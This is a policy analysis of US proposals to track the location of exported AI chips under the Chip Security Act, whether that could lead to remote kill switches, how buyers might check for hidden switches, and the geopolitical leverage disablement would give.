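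On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which had been optional for them (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). They will use it to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or what will happen to companies that decline.

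### The dispute over feasibility

The chip industry has publicly doubted that location checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act, calling the bill's mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warning that they could undermine trust in American chips around the world (SIA 2026).

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia took a different view in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that when technical safeguards came up, the company's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this". He added that they "never put anything in writing", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

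Foster has an interest in the bill and nobody has corroborated the conversation, but other evidence supports the technical point. Engineers have demonstrated a basic ping system on H100s. Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers (*Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*) that the necessary update would not be much work for Nvidia. According to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location*, Nvidia has confirmed since December 2025 that its own software can indicate which country a chip is in.

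The two sides may partly be talking about different things. Nvidia can probably tell which country a recent chip is in if the owner cooperates. It is much harder to build a system that works for every exported chip, including older models, and withstands a well-funded smuggler. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* calls tracking infeasible at scale, but its main example is a GPU in Singapore that might be serving either an American company or one with ties to China. This example gives good reason to doubt how much a chip's location reveals, but little reason to doubt that the location can be measured.

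Commercial worries also help explain the industry's opposition. Nvidia fears that foreign customers who hear about tracking will also suspect a back door, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The company could have this fear and still think the engineering is easy.

### What a seller can do with a location report

A location report gives the American authorities and the chip's supplier information, but they need some other power to act on it. Avellar and Grunewald likewise describe their methods as ways to detect violations, which then need an investigation and, if confirmed, a penalty. Brass and Aarne also discuss geofencing, in which chips lock themselves when they are outside an approved region, but this would be an addition to location reporting.

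| Action against a foreign buyer | Possible without location reports? | What a report adds |
|---|---|---|
| Open an inquiry | Yes, from tips, trade data or company disclosures | Picks out chips that seem to have moved or stopped reporting |
| Inspect a data centre | Yes, if the host country cooperates | Suggests where to look, but gives no right of entry |
| Refuse a licence for more chips | Yes | Supplies a reason |
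| Withhold updates, repairs or support | Yes, within the supplier's contracts | Supplies a reason |
| See who rents the chips | Partly, through audits of customer records | Nothing |
| Slow or stop installed chips | No, unless they have a mechanism for it | Nothing |

Most of these powers already exist. Location reports make them easier to use, because an official who wants to refuse a licence can point to particular chips instead of a general suspicion.

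Compulsory reporting does give buyers one new obligation, to keep responding. A buyer can protect itself from a stop command by disconnecting its chips, but if it has to report their location, disconnecting them makes it look like a smuggler. The US government can also make reporting a condition of further purchases. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, the Biden administration's January 2025 rules did so for one type of authorisation, open only to applicants that could verify their chips had stayed in the intended country.

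Who sees the data first affects how quickly an inquiry starts. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, says that under the bill the companies would hold the location data and tell the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The supplier could then ask the buyer for an explanation before involving the government, but it might report doubtful cases anyway if it feared penalties. Software such as Fleet Intelligence can also reveal how busy an operator's machines are, which may be commercially sensitive.

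False alarms are likely because changes in a data centre's connections, or in the wider internet, can alter ping times without any chip moving, as Brass and Aarne note. Suppose a data centre near Kuala Lumpur has 10,000 chips and normally answers a local landmark in 1 millisecond. A damaged cable then forces its traffic onto a detour that adds 2,000 km in each direction. The reply takes 20 milliseconds longer, so the chips could now be up to 2,100 km from the landmark instead of 100 km, just far enough to include the southern edge of China. This single fault makes all 10,000 chips trigger an alarm at once.

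With location-only reporting, the chips keep running even if a fault prevents them from proving their location. The operator can explain the fault, show its network records, ask for a test from another landmark or invite an inspector. If the same chips were geofenced and had to prove their location to work, they would all stop.

The operator could still suffer if somebody acted on the alarm before checking it. A supplier might hold back an order for new chips, which could delay an expansion by months. If the supplier stopped replacing failed chips, the harm would build more slowly. In a study that Avellar and Grunewald cite, an American computing centre replaced about 0.45 percent of its Nvidia GPUs a year. At that rate the data centre near Kuala Lumpur would lose about 45 of its 10,000 chips in the first year, though failures in other equipment could put more out of use.

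## Whether a US location rule could become a disablement rule

A location report cannot stop a chip, but a foreign buyer may fear that a law requiring such reports would later require an off-switch too. The Chip Security Act is the bill most likely to develop this way. Its sponsors have rewritten it several times, and the June 2026 version leaves much less room for disablement than the first. It still does not ban disablement, and the US government has powers over chip makers that do not depend on the bill.

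### How the bill changed

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act*, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would have given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every exported AI chip. In a second stage, the Secretary would have studied additional mechanisms within a year, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. Throttling, locking and shutdown all modify a chip's functionality, so the study would have covered remote disablement without naming it. The Secretary could then have chosen mechanisms to serve any national security or foreign policy objective, and would have had to require them on all exported chips. In principle, that objective could have been to pressure a government that had nothing to do with smuggling.

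Both passages are missing from the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the annual defence bill in June 2026.

| Subject | Senate text, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification within 180 days | Within a year, some way to verify whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination; inspections or written statements may be enough |
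| Methods to study for later use | Modifying illicitly acquired chips, verifying workloads, and any other method against unauthorised use | Any other method against unauthorised use |
| Purposes of later mechanisms | Include any national security or foreign policy objective | Mainly compliance, detecting diversion and US technology leadership |
| Power to add mechanisms | The Secretary must require those judged appropriate | The Secretary may require them |
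| Kill switches and geofencing | No mention | Nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require them |
| When companies report to BIS | When they have credible information about diversion or tampering | Possibly whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip is not in a forbidden destination |

The intermediate version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 required verification "to the maximum extent practicable" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The June amendment requires verification only as far as it is consistent with the recommendations of a study that the Secretary must first complete.

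Most of these changes favour foreign buyers, but the new reporting rule could hurt them. Under the 2025 text, if a broken cable made a data centre near Kuala Lumpur look farther away, that alone would not have been credible information about smuggling. Under the June text, the Secretary could require the company to report the failed check to BIS unless it fixed the fault within a reasonable time.

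### Does the bill forbid kill switches?

The June clause does not forbid kill switches, although some supporters say that the bill explicitly does. It reads "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to", followed by a list whose first item is to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause therefore means that this section does not oblige the Secretary to require kill switches, but it does not prohibit the Secretary from requiring them.

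The same list preserves the enforcement powers that the Secretary and other agencies have under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and all other laws. Congress could have used stronger wording, such as "Nothing in this section authorises the Secretary to require a kill switch", which would have denied the Secretary that power under the section without affecting other laws. It could have banned the Secretary from requiring one at all by writing "The Secretary may not require a kill switch under this or any other law".

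Supporters could make a better argument from the rest of the text. In the first stage, the Secretary can require only mechanisms that help verify whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, and a kill switch does not verify anything. A Secretary who wanted one would have to rely on the second stage, whose study can include any method of preventing unauthorised use, and disabling a smuggled chip would prevent its use. A court might answer that Congress would probably not have mentioned kill switches if it meant to let the Secretary require them. Either reading is possible, though the word "direct" fits the weaker one better.

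No lawyer appears to have published an analysis of the clause. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, wants the bill to be stricter and criticises its long deadlines and lack of mandatory surprise inspections.

The courts might never settle the question. The June amendment adopts the procedural rules of the Export Control Reform Act, which exempt decisions under that law from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the usual right to challenge an agency in court. Nvidia or a foreign buyer could still claim that the Secretary had violated the Constitution or plainly gone beyond what the law allows, but such cases are hard to win.

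### What the other clauses mean for foreign buyers

The Secretary may require different mechanisms for different regions and parties, based on the risk of diversion, national security interests and foreign policy objectives. Foreign policy is no longer a listed reason for adding mechanisms, but it remains a reason for treating buyers differently. Germany might have to accept only written statements, while the United Arab Emirates might have to accept pings and inspections. Two companies in the same city could also face different rules. A government could try to negotiate lighter requirements, but Washington could tighten them if relations worsened.

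Written statements are easiest for American operators to use. The amendment accepts them from companies with headquarters in the United States, from their subsidiaries, and from other entities that the Secretary considers reliable. An American cloud company's data centre in Frankfurt would qualify if the company kept secure control of its chips, while a German company there would first need the Secretary's approval. This could frustrate governments that pay for locally owned data centres to reduce their dependence on American cloud companies.

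Chips inside the United States are exempt, whoever owns them. The exemption makes some sense in a law about diversion after export, but a foreign government would have to accept checks on its own chips that data centres in the United States do not face.

Some countries have data-localisation laws, which require certain data to stay within their borders. The Secretary must propose ways to apply the rules in such countries and allow flexibility where their laws require it. For example, a local auditor might hold the detailed records and tell BIS only whether all the chips were present. But the clause does not exempt these countries or give their governments a veto.

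The Secretary may also keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip. Under the Senate text, only companies with an export licence or other authorisation would have had to supply this information. The June amendment extends the duty to anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, distribution or physical security, which could include a foreign data centre's security contractor. It also lets the Secretary add any country to the list of forbidden destinations and sets no criteria for doing so.

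The Secretary could require additional mechanisms years after the first rule. If the June wording became law in December 2026, the first rule would be due by December 2027. The Secretary would then review the mechanisms every year from 2028 to 2031 and have up to two years after each review to require improvements. A new requirement could therefore appear as late as 2033, under a different president.

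These improvements would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a country. An owner who kept a chip in place would probably not have to add them, although the Secretary could still check where the chip was. Selling the chip to another local company might bring it under the newer rule.

In return, buyers might get easier access to chips. The 2025 text included the hope that security mechanisms would allow "streamlined and larger shipments" to more countries. The June amendment calls for the Secretary to recommend looser export controls for chips with such mechanisms but does not require loosening, so buyers would have to accept the checks without a guarantee of better terms.

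### Where the bill stood in early December 2026

The Chip Security Act was close to passing, but its final wording was not yet public. In July 2026 Beijing denounced a move to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) explains that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed its own. Negotiators then had to agree on a common text.

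On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott's approval was the last the measures needed to go into the defence bill, and congressional leaders expected to release the package within days, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg reporting. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will very probably become law if it stays in the package.

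Faisal describes the measure as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring, which resembles the June amendment, but this description does not establish whether the kill-switch clause survived. Buyers will need to check whether the final clause still provides only that nothing in the law "directs" the Secretary to require a kill switch, and whether the second stage still covers any method of preventing unauthorised use.

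### What existing law already allows

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states in the Federal Register that its main powers come from the Export Control Reform Act, and these are mostly powers to forbid. BIS can stop a company from exporting, transferring or, in many cases, servicing a chip. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, its November 2026 rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies, threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export-control system. It also threatens to put the people and companies involved on the BIS Entity List, which restricts their access to American goods.

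The legal position is much clearer for some orders to an American vendor than for others:

| Order to the vendor | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Stop selling chips to a buyer | Well established |
| Stop repairs and non-public updates for a sanctioned buyer | Well established in general, though the details depend on the sanctions |
| Withhold a software key that the chip needs | Covered by existing rules, but ordinary AI chips need no such key |
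| Build an off-switch into future exports as a condition of a licence | Probably possible, but untested |
| Send a stop command, or disabling firmware, to chips already sold | Untested |

These powers mainly let BIS forbid things, so they fit offline licensing better than a kill switch. BIS could forbid the vendor to renew a chip's licence, but to use a kill switch, it would have to make the vendor sign a command and send it to a machine in another country.

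The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions, might give the president power to order chips disabled. After declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, the president may prohibit dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest, and may also "direct and compel" them. Government lawyers could argue that a foreign company's chips are such property and that Nvidia must obey because it is an American company. Nvidia could reply that Congress meant the law for freezing assets and blocking transactions, not for ordering engineers to sabotage a customer's equipment. There is no public record of the US government using the law this way against chips, so no court has had to decide the question.

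The closest American precedent did not settle whether the government can force a company to write code. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would help it break into a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple argued that the government could not force it to do so. The FBI then found another way into the phone and dropped the case. An order to disable chips abroad would raise the same question, and it could also force the vendor to break computer-crime laws in the buyer's country.

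A licence condition would avoid much of this difficulty, because the vendor could refuse it by giving up the sale. BIS already sets conditions that go well beyond the chip itself. Under the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, for instance, an exporter seeking a licence for certain sales to China must show that those sales will not divert factory capacity from chips for American customers. BIS could perhaps require an off-switch in the same way. The kill-switch clause would not clearly prevent this, since the Chip Security Act leaves other enforcement powers intact.

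BIS can also act quickly. The November rule took effect three days after the agency filed it for public inspection, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment. Morrison Foerster points out that the rule can apply to people who hold chips but had no part in the original sale. The Commerce Department had already gone further in June 2026, when it used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw two of its models. However, Anthropic could do this because it controlled the service that offered the models, and Nvidia has no known way to remotely disable a chip in someone else's data centre.

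### Would tracking lead to disablement?

The argument that a US location rule would become a disablement rule has three premises: tracking creates a technical channel that could also carry a stop command or a licence, the law leaves officials room to use that channel, and politicians will eventually demand that they do.

The technical argument that a location rule could become a disablement rule is only partly right. A chip needs suitable firmware to answer pings, and the maker could later add a licence check to that firmware. But makers already control their chips' firmware through the signing key, with or without tracking. Inspections and written statements would satisfy the June text without creating any new channel to the chip. The text does not direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, but it does not forbid them. The off-switches most resistant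 to attack would need such changes.

A tracking law would contribute more to disablement by creating a list of chips. Under Petrie's licensing scheme, owners would first send their chips' ID numbers to a regulator, and the record that the Secretary could keep under the bill would already contain much of that information. If chips were later given an off switch, officials could use the record to identify one country's or company's chips. Regular pings would also give owners a reason to keep their chips online and install the maker's updates, which would make a stop command easier to deliver.

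The legal premise is stronger, but much of the legal room for a disablement rule comes from existing laws. Defeating the Chip Security Act would leave BIS free to try an off-switch as a licence condition, and would remove the one clause in which Congress has signalled reluctance about kill switches. A real ban on kill switches in the defence bill, covering licence conditions and emergency orders as well as the new section, would protect foreign buyers better. A later Congress could repeal it, but officials could not get round it with a new regulation.

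Political demand is the hardest premise to judge. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Scott wondered whether technology companies could be trusted without "perpetual oversight", and said that the door to China must be "slammed shut", according to the transcript published by Hendrix. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", as Faisal reports. In these remarks, they demanded tighter control and tracking, but neither called for a kill switch. The bill's sponsors moved away from disablement between 2025 and 2026, even as concern about smuggling grew.

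Successful tracking could either strengthen or weaken support for a disablement rule. If location reports showed that 50,000 American chips were running in Chinese data centres, legislators would ask why nobody could turn them off, and some would probably propose a remote off switch for the next generation. But if tracking made smuggling much harder, it would weaken the main case for disablement. Nobody has run a large enough tracking scheme to know which effect would be stronger.

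Political pressure can also change what companies do without a new law. Nvidia announced compulsory tracking for foreign neoclouds three days before the hearing, and before Congress had passed the Chip Security Act. Martin reports that it also announced a new team for national security and global intelligence. A company under such pressure might accept stricter conditions to keep its export licences. But the fear of losing foreign customers gives Nvidia a strong reason to resist a disablement switch.

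A formal disablement rule under the June text would give buyers some warning, because the Secretary would have to consult the public, study the costs and any new security weaknesses, and report to Congress before adding a mechanism. A licence condition or an emergency order might come without that warning.

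## Whether a buyer can check that no switch exists

A foreign buyer cannot tell from the law what is inside the chips it already owns. Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switch, and nobody has published evidence of one. The Chinese government still questioned Nvidia's claim about one chip in the summer of 2025, and that chip hardly sold in China afterwards.

### The H20 affair

The H20 is a weakened version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. In April 2025 the US government restricted it too, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. The government relented in July. Nvidia soon ordered 300,000 more H20s from TSMC, worth about $3.6 billion, according to a Reuters report that Asia Times cites.

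China's Ministry of State Security had already warned the public on 21 July that manufacturers could hide back doors in foreign chips and use special signals to control devices remotely. The same week, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks for exported AI chips.

On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20 and submit evidence. In a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator alleged serious security problems in Nvidia's chips. It cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features and said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was "already mature". The regulator did not describe a flaw or report that anyone had found such a mechanism in an H20.

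A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and a company could then be fined at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). A formal cybersecurity review would have been a bigger threat. The American memory-chip maker Micron failed one in 2023, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products.

Nvidia denied the same day that its chips had back doors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Tang 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). This did not satisfy Chinese state media. The People's Daily demanded "convincing security proofs", according to The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper, and a social-media account linked to state television said that hardware back doors could allow remote shutdown. China Daily was more careful, citing experts who said such risks would badly damage Nvidia's business "if validated" (Ma 2025, *Zero tolerance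 for chips with security risks*).

Specialists outside China had little evidence to examine. The German technology site Heise knew of no confirmation that the technology existed and could not tell which experts the regulator meant (Heise's *"Sophisticated" backdoors*). Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) reported the accusation without judging it. Readers of his security blog were doubtful. One pointed out that a GPU doesn't normally handle its own network connection, so a remote command would first have to get through the rest of the computer. Another quoted Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, who was "skeptical" because the announcement had so little detail.

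Some Chinese commentators argued only that a back door was possible. Wang Xinxi, a technology columnist quoted in Asia Times, noted that Nvidia's chips have private areas of encrypted data that could hide one.

Over the following weeks the authorities sent notices to a range of Chinese companies discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). By late August Nvidia had told some suppliers to stop producing the chip, Quartz reports. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company still hoped to ship between $2 billion and $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if the political problems eased (Capital Brief). It sold about $50 million worth, according to TrendForce.

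Suspicion was probably not the only cause. Kress blamed geopolitics and competition, and Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. American officials had also made the H20 less welcome in China by saying publicly that it was not advanced and that selling it could hold back Huawei. Later events also point to wider causes. From February 2026 the US government licensed small shipments of the H200, a more powerful chip, to certain Chinese customers. By May Nvidia had earned nothing from these licences and did not know whether China would let the chips in. Its November 2026 forecast of $130 billion in sales for the following quarter still assumes no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centres (secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026)).

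Nvidia nevertheless told investors in its May 2026 quarterly report that American draft bills for mandatory chip features had led the Chinese government to question the H20 publicly, "discouraging customers from purchasing our products". None of the bills had become law.

### Is a kill switch a gift to hackers?

Nvidia answered its critics at greater length in August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber. The post addresses American legislators at least as much as the Chinese regulator. Reber argues that secure systems use several layers of protection so that no single weakness can bring them down, whereas a kill switch would let anyone who gained control of it stop the chip. The owner could never remove a switch built into the hardware. Nvidia's GPUs run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems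 as well as AI data centres, so an attack could do harm far beyond AI.

This argument works best against a stop command that uses one key for every chip, since a thief with that key could shut down all the chips that were online. Under offline licensing, a thief with the licensing key could forge licences, which would help smugglers but would not stop anyone's chips. To stop them, an attacker would have to destroy the key or block renewals until the old licences ran out. Designers could limit the damage from a stolen stop key by giving each chip its own key or by requiring several people to sign each command.

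The key that signs Nvidia's firmware is already a single point of failure. A thief could use it to sign firmware that disables chips, though someone would still have to install that firmware. A kill switch would add a second, probably more dangerous point of failure, because it would be designed to stop chips quickly.

The blog post compares kill switches to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed and the Clinton administration introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted phone calls, but the government could obtain each device's key so that investigators could listen in. Every call carried a block of data that identified the key, and a 16-bit checksum showed whether the block was valid. In 1994 a researcher showed that the checksum was too short. It had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try false blocks until one passed, then make encrypted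 calls that the government could not decode. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* reports that few manufacturers adopted the chip and the project ended in 1996.

The comparison supports only part of Nvidia's case. It shows that customers may reject a product with a government back door, and that even the NSA can design one badly. But the best-known flaw helped users escape the government's control and did not let criminals listen to their calls. CPO Magazine mentions a case that fits Nvidia's warning better. The NSA promoted Dual EC, a method of generating random numbers that the agency could apparently predict. In 2015 Juniper Networks, an American company whose firewalls used Dual EC, found that intruders had altered the firewalls to turn the suspected NSA back door into their own and read protected traffic. (The magazine wrongly attributes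 the firewalls to another company, RSA.)

### The reply from supporters of tracking

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund (CAIS Action Fund) replies that location software is not a back door, which it defines as hidden, undocumented access. It says the chip's owner would know about the software and control it, and that the software could not slow the chip, stop it or read its data. The software would run separately from the AI work, much as temperature monitoring does. Unlike the Clipper Chip, it would need no new hardware or secret algorithms.

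The fund also quotes Nvidia's remark that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", but leaves out the sentence's first word, "optional". The omission matters because the bill would make some form of verification compulsory. But Nvidia has also blurred the distinction between optional and compulsory software, by requiring foreign neoclouds to use its Fleet Intelligence software.

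The fund is right on the main point, since most of Nvidia's case against kill switches does not apply to software that only answers pings. But some technology policy experts fear that location rules could eventually lead to more intrusive controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*.

### Why absence is hard to prove

Nvidia's denial that a switch exists covers its chips' present circuits and firmware. Whether one could be added later by an update depends on who controls the firmware. Nvidia has also promised never to build a switch, but while it holds the signing key it could technically break that promise. In its May 2026 report, Nvidia warns investors that the US government might one day require "chip tracking and throttling mechanisms that could disable or impair GPUs".

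A buyer has good reason to believe Nvidia's denial that a switch exists. Nvidia repeats the denial in a report to investors, where a knowing falsehood could lead to lawsuits and penalties, and it would lose customers everywhere if anyone discovered a switch. But the buyer cannot easily check the denial, for several reasons.

Nvidia has published the source code for part of its Linux driver, but not for the firmware on the chip's control processors. The buyer receives that firmware as machine code, the numeric instructions a processor runs, which people can read only with great effort. Specialists can partly reconstruct what such code does and might recognise an obvious licence check, but they could easily miss a command hidden among thousands of legitimate functions.

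A switch in the silicon would be even harder to find. To inspect a chip fully, a laboratory grinds it down layer by layer and photographs each layer with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and the inspectors would need to know what the circuits were for. In 2023 German researchers tried a simpler task. They photographed four chips and compared the images with design files in which they had made 40 changes. They found 37 of the changes. The three they missed all involved the most modern chip, which was still several generations older than the H100.

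Comparing a chip with its design can reveal that a factory tampered with it, but even a perfect match would not rule out a kill switch, because Nvidia could have put the switch in the design. Testing only a sample could also miss altered chips. If a maker had altered 1 percent of the 10,000 chips in a data centre, destroying 10 at random would cost about $250,000 and give only about a 10 percent chance of including an altered one.

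### What a buyer could do

| Measure | What it would show or prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Auditors found no switch in the version they examined | Slow and expensive, and needs repeating after updates |
| Reproducible or open firmware | The published source code matches the firmware file | The maker gives up trade secrets; no loss of speed |
| Refusing updates | Nobody can add a switch through new firmware | Known security holes stay open, and new AI software may not run |
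| Running disconnected | A remote stop command cannot arrive over the internet | The data centre cannot serve online customers |
| Contractual warranty | Nothing technical, but the buyer can claim damages | Legal fees and possibly a higher price |

Nvidia calls for "independent validation" in its blog post, so it could hardly object to audits in principle. Britain has tried something similar with Huawei. Since 2010 a centre in Banbury, which Huawei pays for and British officials oversee, has examined the company's telecoms equipment. The centre's staff could read the source code, but for years they could not confirm that it matched the code in the equipment on British networks, and the oversight board could offer only limited assurance.

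With reproducible firmware, anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. An auditor can therefore read the code, compile it and compare the file's fingerprint with the one Nvidia publishes. Remote attestation can then show that a chip reports the same fingerprint. The buyer must still trust the chip itself, because Nvidia's own hardware and start-up code produce the report. A dishonest maker could design a chip that reports the expected fingerprint while running different code.

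Open firmware also does not prevent a future switch. If the chip accepts only firmware signed by Nvidia, the buyer can read the code but cannot replace it. Letting the buyer install its own firmware would solve this, but would also let a smuggler remove a location check. As a compromise, the chip could require two signatures for each update, one from Nvidia and one from the buyer or its government. The buyer could then veto a new switch, and Nvidia could veto the removal of a location check. However, the second approval would delay security fixes, and the buyer would have to guard a valuable key of its own.

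Without such a chip, the buyer can still refuse updates. But on Nvidia's recent data-centre chips, part of the firmware comes with the driver, so refusing new firmware also means keeping the old driver. In July 2025 the Ministry of State Security recommended domestic chips for the most sensitive work. For everyone else, it recommended regular software updates and monitoring for suspicious traffic. Those updates protect users from ordinary hackers, but a maker could also use them to add a back door.

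Disconnecting chips protects them from remote commands and can also show whether they need outside contact to keep working. A buyer could run 100 chips for 90 days without any outside connection. If they kept working normally, they evidently did not need a monthly licence or regular contact with a server. At $2 per chip-hour, the test would cost at most $432,000 in lost rental income, and less if the chips did useful offline work meanwhile.

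Such a test is most useful against fail-closed designs, in which a chip stops unless it receives a renewal. A maker could not keep a short licence secret for long, because customers would notice when it ran out. A secret kill switch could lie dormant for years, but it would need a signal, which disconnection would block. Together, the test and disconnection therefore cover most of the possibilities. They would miss a secret timer set to run for several years, or a trigger hidden in ordinary data that staff brought in on a storage device. Both seem far-fetched for a company with Nvidia's reputation to protect, but a defence ministry might still have to consider them.

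Few commercial data centres could stay entirely offline, but operators can keep the GPU servers off the internet and have other machines pass customers' requests to them, while engineers watch for unexpected traffic. This makes a stop command much harder to deliver, though data from outside still reaches the chips.

A warranty could oblige Nvidia to state that its chips contain no switch, to ask before adding one, and to pay for the damage if it broke these promises. Damages would help a company that lost rental income, but they would not restart a hospital's computers. A private contract also would not bind the US government. If the government ordered Nvidia to breach the contract, the company would probably argue that the order excused it. Nvidia already tells investors that export controls may leave it unable to honour warranties and service agreements.

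### Would a declared switch be easier to accept?

A declared switch would at least let the buyer negotiate limits on its use, which is impossible if the maker denies that a switch exists. The buyer could ask who held the key, what could trigger the switch, how much warning to expect and what would happen if the connection failed. It could also test the answers, buy insurance or demand a share in the signing power.

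Declaring one switch would not rule out another, however. Unless the maker opened its firmware, the buyer would still have to trust the documentation. The buyer would also be accepting a known switch in place of one that probably doesn't exist, and the known switch would give hackers the new target that Nvidia describes. Chinese officials treated mere proposals as a reason to avoid the H20, so a real switch is unlikely to have reassured them more.

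Documentation could be much more useful for software that only reports a chip's location. If the maker published the code and the buyer could confirm that its chips ran it, the buyer would know what the software collected and that it contained no stop command. Reproducible firmware and two-signature updates would also make a declared kill switch easier to accept, but they would be even more useful on a chip with no switch. A buyer with a choice should ask for a chip without a switch, and would have reason to accept a declared one mainly if the seller would not supply the chips otherwise.

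## How much leverage a switch adds to the power to stop selling

The US government can already forbid American companies from selling chips to a country. A ban threatens the data centres the country hopes to build but leaves its existing ones running. A switch would also threaten the chips the country already has in operation. How much leverage this would add depends mostly on how soon the buyer would feel the loss and whether it would believe the threat.

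### Leverage and dependency

Leverage is the ability to change another state's conduct by threatening to withhold or stop something it needs. It comes from dependency. A state depends on a supplier if it needs something from that supplier and cannot quickly replace it. But a supplier cannot always use a dependency. An electricity company, for example, has little leverage over a hospital it supplies if the law forbids it to cut hospitals off.

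The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of the power to stop trading in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Every government can interrupt trade across its borders. Suppose a small country sends half its exports to a large neighbour, which sends 2 percent of its exports to the small country. The two flows may be worth the same, but ending them would badly hurt the small country and barely affect the large one. The large country can therefore ask for political favours in return for continuing the trade.

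Hirschman thought this influence depended on how much a country gained from the trade, how long and painful adjusting to its loss would be, and how hard the people who profited from it would lobby to keep it. A switch would mainly make the adjustment more painful, since the country would lose computing power it was already using, with little time to replace it. Lobbying would probably increase too, because a company whose data centre had just stopped would press its government much harder to give way than one waiting for a delivery.

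Ernest Liu and David Yang have since tested Hirschman's predictions with modern data. They found that the United States has less power over its trading partners than the size of its economy would suggest, while China has an outsized influence, according to the Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025). AI chips are probably an exception, because American designers supply nearly all of them.

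In the essay *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman later criticised his own argument. A dependent country has more at stake in the relationship than the dominant one, so it tends to focus more on it and may work harder to escape.

### Cutting others off and watching them

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) extended the study of such power from pairs of trading countries to whole networks. Many economic networks have a few hubs that almost everyone uses. A state with authority over a hub can cut others off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the result as a bargaining advantage a state gains from its position in a network.

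One of Farrell and Newman's cases is SWIFT, the messaging service that some 11,000 financial institutions use to send payment instructions. When the United States and its European allies agree, they can watch SWIFT's traffic and cut countries off from it. The United States can also collect a great deal of information from American internet companies, but Farrell and Newman argue that it lacks the domestic institutions to make those companies cut other countries off. To cut others off, a state therefore needs suitable laws and agencies as well as a hub.

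Location reporting fits the panopticon effect, and disablement fits the chokepoint effect. With a list of where a country's chips are, American officials would know how much computing power it had and which sites mattered most. If they also knew from the chipmaker's software that the chips were nearly always busy, they could guess how badly the country needed its next shipment, which would help them in a negotiation.

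The US government can already cut off the supply of new AI chips, because it has an agency that can block sales and a handful of American designers it can give orders to. It lacks comparable control over installed chips, which have no known remote off switch.

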